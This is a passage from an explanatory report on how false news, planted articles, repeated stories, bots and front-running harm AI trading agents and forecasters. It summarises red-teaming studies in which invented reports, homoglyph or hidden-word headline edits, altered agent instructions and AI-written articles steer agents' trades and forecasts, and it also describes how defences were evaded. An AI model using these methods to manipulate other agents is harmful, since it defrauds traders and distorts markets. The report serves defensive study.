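To see what false reports would cost, Wang and Saxena ran the agent day by day through two months of past prices for six stocks. The agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A single false report made little difference to the final balance. On average, the account finished $30 better off after one piece of false good news, and $125 better off after one piece of false bad news, than with neither. Ordinary price movements affected the balance much more than one forced trade did.

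The researchers then repeated the false reports throughout the two months. Each piece of false good news led the agent to buy $16,000 to $17,000 worth of shares, so an attacker could direct most of the account's buying power without access to the account.

Yet the victims of this campaign finished with an average of $1,309 more than they would have had otherwise, because prices happened to rise. Micron, a maker of memory chips, accounted for most of this with a gain of $4,904. The average for the other five stocks was about $590, and the agent that bought Apple lost $698. Even the profitable accounts took on more risk, since their largest fall from a previous peak was 7.9 percentage points worse on average.

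A campaign of false bad news cost the agent an average of $309 per stock by keeping it out of rising stocks. The campaign cost it between $670 and $799 on each of three stocks, but left it $353 better off on Meta and $45 better off on Apple, and made no difference on Microsoft. The attacker controlled which way the agent traded, but whether this helped or hurt the agent depended on how prices moved.

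These results don't show how much the attacker would earn, because the simulation used historical prices, which the agent's orders couldn't move. A two-month campaign would also be hard to sustain for some of the claims. In the bad-news test, the agent kept reading that the chief executive had been arrested, and nobody ever denied it. In the Emulex case, the company exposed the false press release within an hour.

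### Three other experiments

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested hidden changes to genuine headlines on a trading system that combined a price-forecasting model with FinBERT, a small language model that rates financial text as positive or negative. The system managed a simulated $1 million in ten large American stocks for 14 months and made 19.22% with unaltered headlines.

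In one type of attack, the researchers replaced letters in a company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same. The system then failed to match 99.1% of the headlines with the right company, so it overlooked genuine news. In the other, they added hidden words about losses and layoffs, which reversed the system's rating of 65.6% of headlines. They simulated about 8,000 attacks, each altering the headlines about one stock on one day.

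The altered letters reduced the return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, and the hidden words reduced it by 3.18 points. In the worst case, interfering with headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024 reduced it by 17.7 points, or about $177,000. That figure covers the whole 14 months, although the paper's abstract calls it a reduction in annual returns. An attack could also raise the return. Altering the letters in headlines about Nvidia on 29 February would have increased it by 4.58 points.

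One day could matter this much because a different trade changes how much cash the system has the next day, and the worst day came near the start of the simulation, leaving more than a year for the consequences to build up. But the size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Without any news, the system returned 7.9% over the entire period, only about 11 points less than with it, so it is odd that losing one day's news about one company could lower the return by more than losing all the news.

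This suggests that the simulation was very sensitive to small changes of any kind. Rizvani and colleagues' main tests don't include a harmless change for comparison, such as skipping a random trade, so it is hard to tell how much of the average loss came from the attack itself and how much from disturbing an unusually profitable sequence of trades.

These hidden changes are easier to catch than an ordinary false sentence. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small filter that restored the original letters and stopped that attack every time, although they warn that an attacker could use other characters. They also surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology, and 24 thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a bad trade.

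In a second experiment, on bitcoin, *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) created false news by making small changes to real articles, such as altering a figure or reversing the direction of a price movement. It did this for each of 60 days in March and April 2023. The software tracked which changes had affected the agent's decisions and used those more often. The false news changed 16 of the 60 decisions (26.67%).

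The software could also alter the agent's own instructions, for example to make it overconfident, which an attacker who can only post in public cannot do. It changed 14 decisions without this access and 16 with it, a difference too small to show that the access had a real effect.

The most successful attack reduced the agent's profit only slightly, from 23.50% on genuine news to 22.27%. Three less successful attacks, which changed between 9 and 13 decisions, raised the profit to between 39.86% and 52.73%, even though Liu and colleagues' measure counted them as successful.

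Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, measured only the effect of false news on the portfolio. They gave agents $5,000 to trade about 100 large technology and other stocks during October 2025, with no trading fees. An agent that could choose its own research tools made 7.81% without news and 11.59% with genuine news. When the researchers fed it invented crises and breakthroughs, it still made 5.26%, but this was less than it made without news.

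The gap between 11.59% and 5.26% is only about $317 over a single month. When it received genuine news, the agent at one point had almost 80% of its money in one stock, so one lucky choice could account for much of the difference.

A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, made 5.83% with the false news. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its normal result, but elsewhere in the paper the same type of agent makes only about 0.9% under normal conditions. Either the false news helped or the two tests weren't comparable. The paper's most dramatic result, a 61% loss, came from a test in which the researchers falsified the agent's record of its own holdings rather than the news. The agent therefore kept selling shares it no longer had and built up an enormous short position.

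### Why the results cannot be ranked

It would be tempting to conclude that Wang and Saxena's method is more than twice as effective as Liu and colleagues', because 62% is more than twice 27%. But the four experiments gave attackers different powers and measured different things:

| Study | What the attacker altered | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One added news item | Any change in action or number of shares | 61.7% of decisions |
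| Rizvani and colleagues | Headlines about one stock on one day | Return over 14 months | Average cost of 3.67 or 3.18 points |
| Liu and colleagues | News every day, and the agent's instructions | Change in action | 26.67% of decisions |
| Yan and colleagues | News and social media posts | Return over one month | 5.26% instead of 11.59% |

Even the two success rates aren't directly comparable. Wang and Saxena could invent anything, including a chief executive's arrest, whereas Liu and colleagues kept only items that resembled the original article and were hard to recognise as false. A subtle change to a bitcoin article should have less effect than a false report of such an arrest.

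The two studies also use different baselines. Wang and Saxena asked the same question with and without a false item, so each comparison began from the same situation. Liu and colleagues compared two agents that each ran for 60 days and kept a record of earlier news and decisions. After a false item changed one decision, the agents' records differed, which could make their decisions differ on later days too. Some of the 16 changes might therefore be delayed effects of the same false story.

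A fair ranking would require testing the same agents on the same days against the same attacker. It would also need separate measures of changed decisions and lost money, because Liu and colleagues found that the two can move in opposite directions.

### How far the results apply to real agents

Wang and Saxena's main test could underestimate the danger because it placed the false item after the genuine news, under a label that marked it as adversarial, which a real attacker would not include. In a smaller test with 12 of the strongest items and three stocks, the attack's success rate against the same agent rose from 34% to 60% when the researchers removed the label and put the item first.

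Most of the other limitations make the results harder to apply to the agents people use now. Models stronger than GPT-4o-mini resisted some kinds of false information in the same study, though not all. The test agent also couldn't search for a second source. This is somewhat realistic, because none of the 15 academic designs in Wang and Saxena's companion study both checked where news came from and compared it with other outlets. But an agent connected to a brokerage account through Claude or ChatGPT may well be able to search the web.

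An agent that can search may still accept a false report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that plan an investigation, run many searches and write a long report. They used newer models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, and 100 research tasks that were not about trading. When the researchers added one misleading document to the search results, the agents adopted its false conclusion in 54.7% of their reports on average. The researchers had made up this conclusion, and the agents never reached it without the document.

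The apparent source mattered here too, but less than in the trading experiment. The agents adopted the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when the document looked like a research paper from a prestigious institution, and 37.5% of the time when it looked like a social media post. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five AI models with web search could identify as misleading when asked to check them. The information needed to reject the documents was therefore available, but the agents often failed to look for it or use it while working on a larger task.

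The trading experiments also cover short periods. Wang and Saxena's main results come from one day and their profit figures from two months, while Yan and colleagues' results come from one month. An agent that follows trends could behave quite differently in a long decline, when its baseline decision would more often be to sell.

The most important missing test is one in which genuine news contradicts the false report. Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines, and the false report still changed the agent's decision every time on the three stocks they tested. But the added headlines were 12 general items about the economy, repeated, and none was about the company. The test shows that a false report can stand out in a crowded news feed, but not what the agent would do if the next headline said that the chief executive had just appeared at a press conference.

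## What happens when many accounts or news sites repeat the same false story?

An AI agent can become much more confident in a false story after reading it in several places, even if every version came from one person. During the tariff rumour of April 2025, Reuters cited CNBC, so its story added no evidence beyond CNBC's, but an agent that counted headlines would have counted both.

### When agreement should persuade

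Agreement between sources is good evidence when each has checked the story separately, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. It is much weaker when they got the story from one another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose an agent is assessing a claim that a regulator is investigating a company. Before reading any news, it puts the odds at 1 to 20, which is a probability of just under 5%. Suppose also that a news report of this kind is five times as likely to appear if the investigation is real as if it isn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 5, so three of them give:

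(1/20) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 6.25

Odds of 6.25 to 1 are a probability of about 86%. But if two of the reports copied the other one, they would have appeared whether or not the investigation was real. They therefore multiply the odds by 1, which leaves odds of 5 to 20, or a probability of 20%. An agent that sells whenever the probability passes 50% would sell only if the reports were independent.

Many sources are only partly independent. For example, two newspapers might interview different people about the same leaked document. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a formula for how many independent sources such a group is worth:

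k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here k is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent sources to 1 for pure copies. The formula assumes that every source's errors follow a bell curve with the same spread. If ρ is 0.5, three reports provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones, and the probability in the example rises to about 36%. Even a thousand such reports provide less evidence than two independent ones, so they could not raise the probability above 56%.

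*Split the Labor* (2026) turns the same reasoning into a method for AI systems. The method adds up one term per source and gives less weight to sources that depend on each other. The arithmetic is easy once the agent knows which sources are dependent, but a news feed rarely includes that information.

### Copying in ordinary news

Honest news outlets often copy each other. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the archive and would have missed many matching articles.

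They also labelled 150 of the matching pairs by hand, with help from an AI assistant. In 123 pairs, the articles shared a source, usually because both outlets had published the same news agency story or had the same owner. Most of the others matched only because of standard text such as login pages. An agent therefore shouldn't reject a story just because 20 newspapers printed it word for word, but it should give the story roughly the weight of one report.

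Metales and colleagues tested whether language models do this by showing four of them false claims about people. The people were invented so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted as true. The reports in each group carried the names of different invented outlets.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports |
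|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% |

Copies had a very large effect on two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4. For the two Gemini models, the increase from one report to three copies was small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost anything it read once, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted differently worded reports significantly more often than identical ones. Different wording doesn't establish that the reporting was separate, however, because a language model can now reword an article in seconds.

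Repeating a false claim more often didn't always make the models more likely to accept it. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Acceptance also depended on the names of the outlets. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

Telling models that the reports shared a source worked poorly when Metales and colleagues tried it. Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly changed their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and rejected every claim about an invented person, including the true ones. It had accepted 64% of false claims after a single report, so it would have accepted about that many here if it had simply counted the copies as one report.

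Newer models also struggle with this. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 medical papers, some of which reported on the same clinical trial. In three test cases, the model always recognised which paper described a separate trial. But when it weighed the evidence in another conversation, it always counted a second paper on the same trial as independent confirmation. Telling it to group papers by trial eliminated the mistake in two later cases. These few cases all come from medicine, where trial registration numbers make papers much easier to group than news stories.

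Telling a model to count each source only once can also make its estimates worse. Shao and colleagues created artificial problems with known correct probabilities, in which two sources each issued three reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly. When the errors in a source's three reports were independent, their estimates got worse because they ignored four of the six useful reports. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when each source's reports were independent or only weakly related, and better when they were strongly related or pure copies.

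Other studies suggest that exact copying is becoming less of a problem than rewording. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models strongly discount exact repetitions. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that reworded repeats could still influence answers, although larger models' answers tended to change less. Attackers who can reword a story with a language model have little reason to publish exact copies.

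### Five hundred forecasts and a few planted articles

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on planted news coverage, which measured forecasts rather than trades. It used 500 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known, mostly from the prediction market Polymarket. One was whether Tether, the company behind a widely used cryptocurrency, would become insolvent in 2025. The AI forecasters could search 17.4 million real news articles, but only those collected in the 60 days before the forecast date.

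For each question, a forecaster wrote search queries and retrieved the 20 closest articles. It rated their relevance, summarised the best ones and made five forecasts, and the software took the median. Lu and Zhang built three versions from small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first used Qwen2.5. The second used the same model but added a stricter relevance filter and instructions to be sceptical of speculative reports. The third used Hermes 3, based on a different family of models.

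The researchers then added AI-written articles that supported a chosen answer. They counted a forecast as flipped if it crossed 50% towards that answer, and excluded forecasts already on that side. One article in favour of "yes" flipped 56% of the plain Qwen forecaster's eligible forecasts, three flipped 70%, and ten flipped 89%. In another test, five articles arguing against each original forecast flipped 69% for plain Qwen and 73% for the sceptical version. The researchers tested Hermes only with articles in favour of "yes", and five of them flipped 76%.

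In the Tether example, the forecast rose from 15% to 95% after five false articles, although traders on the prediction market had put the probability at 9%. The forecaster's explanations described the invented events as confirmed.

Not all of these flips came from the false content. Running the plain forecaster again flipped 12% of its forecasts, and five neutral articles on the same topic flipped between 17% and 32%, depending on the forecaster and direction. Subtracting the effect of neutral articles leaves 41 to 54 percentage points for five false ones. Lu and Zhang didn't test the effect of just one neutral article, so false content probably accounted for between 26 points of the 56%, if one neutral article has as much effect as five, and 44 points, if it adds nothing to the 12% from rerunning.

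The published neutral article about Tether contained AI-written claims about subpoenas and a shortfall of nearly $1 billion. These claims could alarm a careful reader too, so subtracting the effect of the neutral articles may remove some of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

A bigger reservation is that the forecasters were poor even before the attack. Lu and Zhang graded them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Plain Qwen scored 0.159 without any news and 0.250 with genuine news. Answering 15% to every question, the share that turned out to be "yes", would have scored 0.127. Genuine articles tended to push these small models towards "yes" regardless of what the articles said. Planted articles in favour of "no" improved plain Qwen's score from 0.250 to 0.217, because most correct answers were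 "no".

The experiment also can't show that the models treated extra articles as confirmation. Five planted articles made up more of what the forecaster read than one did, and may have crowded out genuine news. Testing five copies of one article against five separate articles would have helped distinguish these explanations. Metales and colleagues controlled for crowding by placing three copies of a claim among seven unrelated reports. phi4 still accepted 93% of the false claims, so repetition mattered by itself, at least for that model.

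### Why stricter filtering backfired

The sceptical forecaster was more accurate than the plain one on genuine news, but false articles moved its forecasts further. After subtracting the effect of neutral articles, five articles favouring "yes" raised its forecasts by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the plain version.

Lu and Zhang attribute this to the relevance filter, because raising the standard for relevance removed genuine articles faster than planted ones. The planted articles dealt directly with the question and averaged 5.8 out of 6 for relevance. Genuine articles averaged 3.4, since real news often touches on a question only in passing. The plain forecaster kept up to ten articles, of which 4.1 were planted on average. The sceptical one kept at most five, of which 3.7 were planted.

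This explanation is convincing, but the two versions also had different instructions, so the filter may not account for the whole difference. The same problem could affect a trading agent that searches for news about one company and keeps only the closest matches, because a story invented about that company will match very well.

The claimed publisher made almost no difference. Forecasts rose by 21.5 points when the articles carried the names of major news agencies and by 21.2 points when they carried the names of obscure websites. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores where news comes from. But the model may never have seen the names, because the prompts they publish have no field for the publisher and the final forecast relies on summaries of the articles.

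This would explain why other experiments found that sources do matter. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting claims, each with a named source. The models' answers generally favored claims from government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

Repetition easily overturned that preference. When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media version twice and the government version once, every model switched to the social media version, even when both copies named the same user. When the researchers instead listed two users above a single copy of the text, the models mostly kept the government version. Repeating the text therefore influenced the models more than adding users did. Instructions to ignore repetition helped but usually weren't enough. Further training of one small model, combined with such instructions,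 reduced the effect by up to 79%.

### Three defences and how they failed

Lu and Zhang tested three defences on the plain Qwen forecaster. Each worked well against the original attack and poorly against a modified one.

The simplest defence was a list of approved publishers. The software discarded every article that didn't come from one of the 2,000 most common publishers in the archive. Planted articles from unknown websites then flipped only 14% of forecasts, about as many as changed when the forecaster was run again. But the software didn't check whether an article really came from the publisher it named. The same articles flipped 77% of forecasts when they carried approved names. Such a list therefore needs proof of each article's origin, such as a digital signature.

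Another defence made a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any news, and took the median. One planted article then flipped 18% of forecasts instead of 56%, because a single extreme value barely affects a median. The method also improved accuracy on genuine news. It failed once false articles were in the majority, because if four out of seven forecasts rely on planted articles, the median is one of those four. Five planted articles in favour of "yes" flipped 52% of forecasts.

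The last defence was a filter for machine-written text. Language models tend to choose predictable words, so the filter measured how predictable each article was and removed the most predictable ones. It removed every planted article, along with 5% of genuine news. When the researchers generated articles with more varied wording, the filter caught only 31% of them, and the rest flipped 67% of forecasts. Such a filter also doesn't check whether a story is true, so it would let through a lie written by a person and could block an honest company announcement drafted with AI.

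The researchers didn't test the defences together. A combination should be harder to beat, since an attacker would need approved names, a majority of the articles and less predictable wording.

### Counting sources instead of articles

A more direct approach is to find the copies and show the model only one of them. Metales and colleagues tried this in a simulation in which models read a stream of true and false claims and decided which to accept. When the models saw only one report from each group of copies, the share of copied false claims they accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

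Simple counting rules did much worse. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true claims had fewer reports. Requiring two separate sources sounds safer, but it let in 57% of copied lies. The software recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, and each one it missed looked like a new source. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is:

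1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%

The attacker could therefore beat the rule by sending more copies. The rule also rejected half of the true claims, which had only one source in the simulation. A trading agent using this rule would miss many genuine stories or act on them late.

Three language models each rewrote 200 articles, and the software failed to link any of the rewrites to the originals. Metales and colleagues therefore built a second test, which measures how many of the names, dates and figures in a later article are new. An independent reporter usually finds another witness or number, while a rewrite tends to keep the old ones. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. When phi4 added invented details to make the rewrites look original, the test still caught 74%.

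The test was much worse at recognising human rewrites. It detected only 17% of the pairs of articles that journalists had based on the same source, because the journalists had usually added their own details. An agent using the test would still count many articles based on one press release as separate sources.

Neither test helps when two parties agree on a lie and write about it separately. Metales and colleagues call this collusion and leave it unsolved. The false articles in Lu and Zhang's experiment were closer to collusion than to copying, because the model wrote each one separately and could invent different quotes and figures. Removing copies would probably have left most of them in place.

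### Bots, promoters and pump groups

The same problem arises on social media, where posts are shorter and many more people appear to confirm the story. An agent may read individual posts or receive statistics computed from them. *AIMM* (2025), a system for spotting share manipulation on social media, counts how many posts mention a company each day and how many different authors wrote them, and averages how positive the posts are. One busy account can inflate the number of posts, but inflating the number of authors takes Sybil accounts, which appear to belong to different people although one party runs them all.

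Pump groups use social media to organise pump-and-dump schemes, usually in cryptocurrencies that few people trade. *PumpSense* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which prices rose by more than 60% within minutes. Organisers and early buyers took most of the profits, while most ordinary traders lost money. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) identified 91 such operations involving 60 meme coins (cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes). Prices fell by a median of 56% after the peak.

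In *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (2026), Moura, Paoletti and colleagues looked for pumps without starting from known groups. They analysed more than 20 million messages from 14,499 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app, from July 2021 to July 2022. They found 9,799 sudden bursts of messages, each about a particular cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency's price and trading volume jumped after 302 of these bursts, and 120 remained after the researchers checked for other causes, such as movements in the whole market.

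Of those 120 events, 47 looked like pump-and-dump schemes, because the price soon lost most of its gain or trading nearly stopped. Fewer than 1 in 200 bursts ended in an apparent pump-and-dump. An agent that bought after every burst would usually have seen no lasting price movement to profit from, and would sometimes have bought from the organisers near the peak.

Reading the messages more carefully probably wouldn't have helped, because Moura and colleagues found no clear difference in language between pump messages and ordinary discussion. Their method can't warn an agent in time either, because it identifies a burst by comparing a day with the days before and after it, and a pump only once the price has fallen. It may also mistake a short-lived honest rumour for a pump.

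Bots can make a coin look popular without any organised group of buyers. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading*, studied 6,000 meme coins on pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a coin and comment on it. They used a language model to look for comments that were pure hype and didn't respond to anyone. Coins with such comments tended to reach higher peaks and take longer to collapse. The bots may have attracted buyers, but more bots may also have commented on coins that were already popular. The study flagged any coin with at least two suspicious comments, so it probably mistook some enthusiastic people for bots.

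There is less evidence about paid promoters. Luo and colleagues describe how a well-known trader could buy a coin early, use bots to create excitement and false trading volume, and then sell to followers who copy the purchase. They measured the bots but did not establish who controlled or paid for them. A promoter with real followers can also attract genuine comments from people who believe the promotion. Those comments would inflate the popularity figures an agent relies on, even if software removed every bot.

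### How many false posts does it take?

In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how a trading system's behaviour changed as false posts made up more of its input. In their main system, one GPT-4o-mini agent analysed social media, while others analysed news and company finances. A coordinating agent combined their conclusions, and other components checked risk and placed trades. The system traded Apple shares using past data from November 2021.

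The researchers compared AI-written posts that were randomly positive or negative with posts that were always strongly negative, as in a short-and-distort campaign. The table shows how the results differed from those of the same system without planted posts, averaged over five runs. The Sharpe ratio measures risk-adjusted return by dividing the average return by how much returns vary.

| Share of posts read that were planted | Return, negative posts | Sharpe ratio, negative posts | Sharpe ratio, random posts |
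|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.6 points | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| 30% | −3.2 points | −5.5 | +1.1 |
| 45% | −3.6 points | −6.0 | +2.0 |
| 60% | −4.3 points | −6.2 | +1.0 |
| 75% | −4.4 points | −6.1 | +0.6 |

Random posts had little effect on the system's forecasts because the positive and negative ones largely cancelled out. Negative posts all pushed the same way, so their effect accumulated. At 15%, they made the social media agent much more pessimistic but barely affected the return. By 30%, the risk-adjusted return had collapsed, and more posts did little further damage.

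The coordinating agent's forecasts changed only about half as much as the social media agent's, because it also received analysis of news and company finances. Sua and colleagues found that the damage also depended on how they organised the agents. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5, another small model, risk-adjusted returns again fell sharply at 30%.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. The Sharpe ratio is an annual measure, and with only one month of data, a few unusual days can change it dramatically. Random posts raised the month's return by 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points, presumably by luck, so even posts that push in no consistent direction could shift the result by a couple of points. The losses from negative posts were larger, but not enormously. The researchers acknowledge that the results might be quite different in a long market decline.

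Sua and colleagues also set the share of planted posts directly, so the experiment didn't test whether a platform or filter would have blocked them. How hard it is to reach 30% depends on the company. If an agent reads the ten most prominent posts each day, an attacker needs to place three of them. That would be difficult for Apple, which people discuss constantly, but might take only a handful of accounts for a small company that people rarely mention.

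### What an account's history can reveal

Sybil accounts often leave traces that can't be seen in any single post. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined coordinated Chinese-language accounts active in Japanese-language discussions on X. Most were new and short-lived, and their ID numbers showed that they were created around the same time. Just 30 texts made up 40% of their posts, and more than half of their mentions were of other accounts in the group. Ordinary software could detect all these patterns without judging whether any post was true.

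Another way to find coordination is to look for accounts that share unusually similar material. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) compares the posts that accounts repost, the hashtags they use and the websites they link to. The method considers only accounts with at least ten relevant posts, and only items that at least ten accounts have shared. It would therefore miss a group of accounts that each posted one false report about a company and then stopped posting.

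Detecting bots is different from detecting coordination, and often less useful. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) checked about 28,900 accounts that discussed COVID-19 with Botometer, a tool that estimated how likely an account was to be a bot. Coordinated accounts scored no differently from others, and many of the highest scores belonged to openly automated accounts that share scientific papers. An agent that ignored every bot could miss an honest automated feed of company announcements and still believe false claims posted by a coordinated group of people.

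*Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026) describes how bots involved in financial scams change their behaviour to avoid detection. Repeated text is one of the easiest clues, but it is now less reliable because language models can word the same claim differently for each account.

Platforms can make some kinds of deception harder by publishing more about each account. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) found that accounts with false locations became less active after X began showing where accounts were based. An account that shows its true location can still post false claims, and an agent can use account information only if its data feed includes it. An agent that receives only the text of a post or a daily sentiment score can't run many checks on an account's history.

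Manipulators can get around checks on account age by buying or stealing established accounts. *Just in Plain Sight* (2025) studied a largely automated campaign that spread illegal material on X. About half of the automated accounts were less than a week old, but accounts more than a year old produced roughly 88% of the automated posts. The researchers suspect that the campaign's operators had bought or hacked the older accounts. A market manipulator could use the same kinds of accounts, although this campaign had nothing to do with finance. *Attentional DoS* (2026) cites an earlier study that identified repost bots by buying them on a black market.

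Hired people are even harder to detect, because their accounts are genuine and their posts don't show that they were paid. The account of a promoter who has discussed shares for ten years will look normal before the paid post and probably afterwards. A hijacked account may need to post only once. When hackers took over the Associated Press account in 2013, it had been posting real news for years, so checks for new accounts, repeated text or coordinated posting would have found nothing wrong.

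## How can other traders profit from an agent's predictable orders?

A trader who knows that an AI agent is about to buy can buy first, then sell after the agent's order has pushed up the price. The trader might see the order before it goes through, predict it from the agent's past behaviour, or cause it with a false report. Checking the news helps only against the false report, so an agent can still lose money by acting on a report that it has correctly judged to be true.

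### What the law allows

Suppose an agent places an order for $100,000 worth of shares. If its broker sees the order and buys some for itself first, the broker is front-running its customer. American brokerage rules generally forbid this, and the EU's Market Abuse Regulation treats a client's pending order as inside information for whoever carries it out. MiCA, the EU's law on crypto markets, has a similar rule. On many blockchains, however, strangers can see a pending order, and it is much less clear whether they break any law by trading ahead of it.

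Predicting an order from public information is ordinary competition. Traders have long bought shares they expect index funds to need soon. An AI agent could be easier to predict than a fund manager, because a rival can give the same public model the same news and see the output. Wang and Saxena's test agent was so consistent that someone with a copy of its instructions could have predicted its orders almost perfectly.

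Deliberately causing an order with a false report is fraud or market manipulation in both the United States and the EU. It also gives the attacker the best information about that order, because whoever writes the report knows roughly when agents will read it and which way they will trade. In Wang and Saxena's two-month simulation, each piece of false good news led the agent to buy at least $16,000 worth of shares.

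*When Hallucination Costs Millions* (2025) introduces a test of AI agents in crypto markets. It argues that gaps in crypto regulation permit deception that would be illegal in traditional markets. This is fair for some trading tactics, but ordinary fraud law also covers crypto.

### How a sandwich attack works

When someone trades on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, their signed transaction waits in a public queue called the mempool unless they take precautions. Anyone can see what the trader wants to buy, how much they will spend and the least they will accept in return. Whoever builds the next block of transactions decides which ones to include and in what order (University of Illinois, 2025).

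In a sandwich attack, a bot that sees a pending purchase buys the same asset just before the purchase goes through and sells it just after. The bot's profit depends on how far the victim's purchase moves the price.

Many blockchain trades go through automated exchanges, which are programs that hold reserves of two currencies and set the price with a formula. In the simplest kind, the product of the two reserves stays constant:

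x × y = k

Suppose x is 1,000 ETH (ether) and y is 2,000,000 USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to be worth one dollar. The price starts at 2,000 USDC per ETH, and k is 2 billion. An agent then spends 100,000 USDC, which raises the USDC reserve to 2,100,000. Ignoring fees, it receives:

1,000 − 2,000,000,000 / 2,100,000 = 47.62 ETH

Now suppose an attacker sees the order and buys first with 50,000 USDC:

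| Step | USDC reserve | ETH reserve | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| Attacker spends 50,000 USDC | 2,050,000 | 975.61 | 24.39 ETH |
| Agent spends 100,000 USDC | 2,150,000 | 930.23 | 45.38 ETH |
| Attacker sells 24.39 ETH | 2,095,068 | 954.62 | 54,932 USDC |

The attacker gains about 4,930 USDC, and the agent receives 4.7% less ETH than it otherwise would have. The result would be the same whether the agent was reacting to a hoax or a genuine announcement.

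A slippage limit would have stopped this attack. If the agent had expected 47.62 ETH and set a limit of 1%, the exchange would have cancelled the purchase unless it could deliver at least 47.14 ETH. The attacker's purchase left only 45.38 ETH for the agent, so the order would have failed. The attacker could then have sold the 24.39 ETH back for the original 50,000 USDC, losing only fees.

But attackers can see the limit in the pending order, so a more careful one would buy less. By spending about 10,320 USDC, they could leave the agent with exactly 47.14 ETH and still gain about 1,050 USDC. A 0.1% limit would reduce the gain to about 105 USDC, which might not cover the attacker's costs. An agent can therefore cap its loss by setting a slippage limit, but if the limit is loose, it should expect to lose most of the amount the limit allows.

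### What these attacks cost traders

Popular statistics can greatly exaggerate losses from sandwich attacks. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a 2026 article on the forum of Flashbots, a developer of private trading routes, describes a user who spent $1.44 on an obscure token. A public dashboard recorded a $1.79 million loss on the trade because it mispriced the tokens left over from the attack. Three mistakes like this accounted for about 99% of the sandwich profits that the dashboard reported over 30 days.

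Correcting them reduced the average cost per sandwiched trade from roughly $98 to $22. Across all trading on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges, the cost was 0.0037% of the amount traded, or $3.70 on $100,000. This average includes the 95% of volume that used private routes and never entered the public queue. If nearly all the losses fell on the remaining 5%, the rate there would be about twenty times higher, or $74 on $100,000.

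Private routes reduce the danger but don't eliminate it. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched three years of records from six blockchains for sandwich attacks on trades that should have had some protection. They found 28 million attacks on Solana, a fast blockchain popular for trading meme coins, and about 71,000 on the other five combined. Attackers made over $346 million after fees, almost all of it on Solana, where they averaged about $12 per attack.

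These figures measure the attackers' profits, which can differ from the victims' losses. Heimbach and colleagues inferred attacks from the order of trades, so they could have counted some ordinary buying and selling as sandwiches. To reduce this risk, they included only bots with at least 100 apparent sandwiches, at least 60% of them profitable, which also excluded occasional attackers.

### Predicting an order without seeing it

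Heimbach and colleagues found a bot that apparently predicted its victims' trades on Base, a blockchain where pending orders are normally hidden. Three wallets bought tokens more than 230 times, roughly every two minutes and with a similar amount of ether each time. The bot bought shortly before many of these purchases and sold shortly after, usually in a block next to the victim's.

The bot made a profit on only 51% of its attacks, compared with 99% for another bot that probably saw pending orders through a software leak. This supports the idea that the first bot was guessing. But the wallets bought a different token each time, so the bot couldn't have known what to buy from a regular schedule alone. It must also have found a pattern in the choice of token, or had another source of information. Its 239 attacks earned a total of only $206 before fees.

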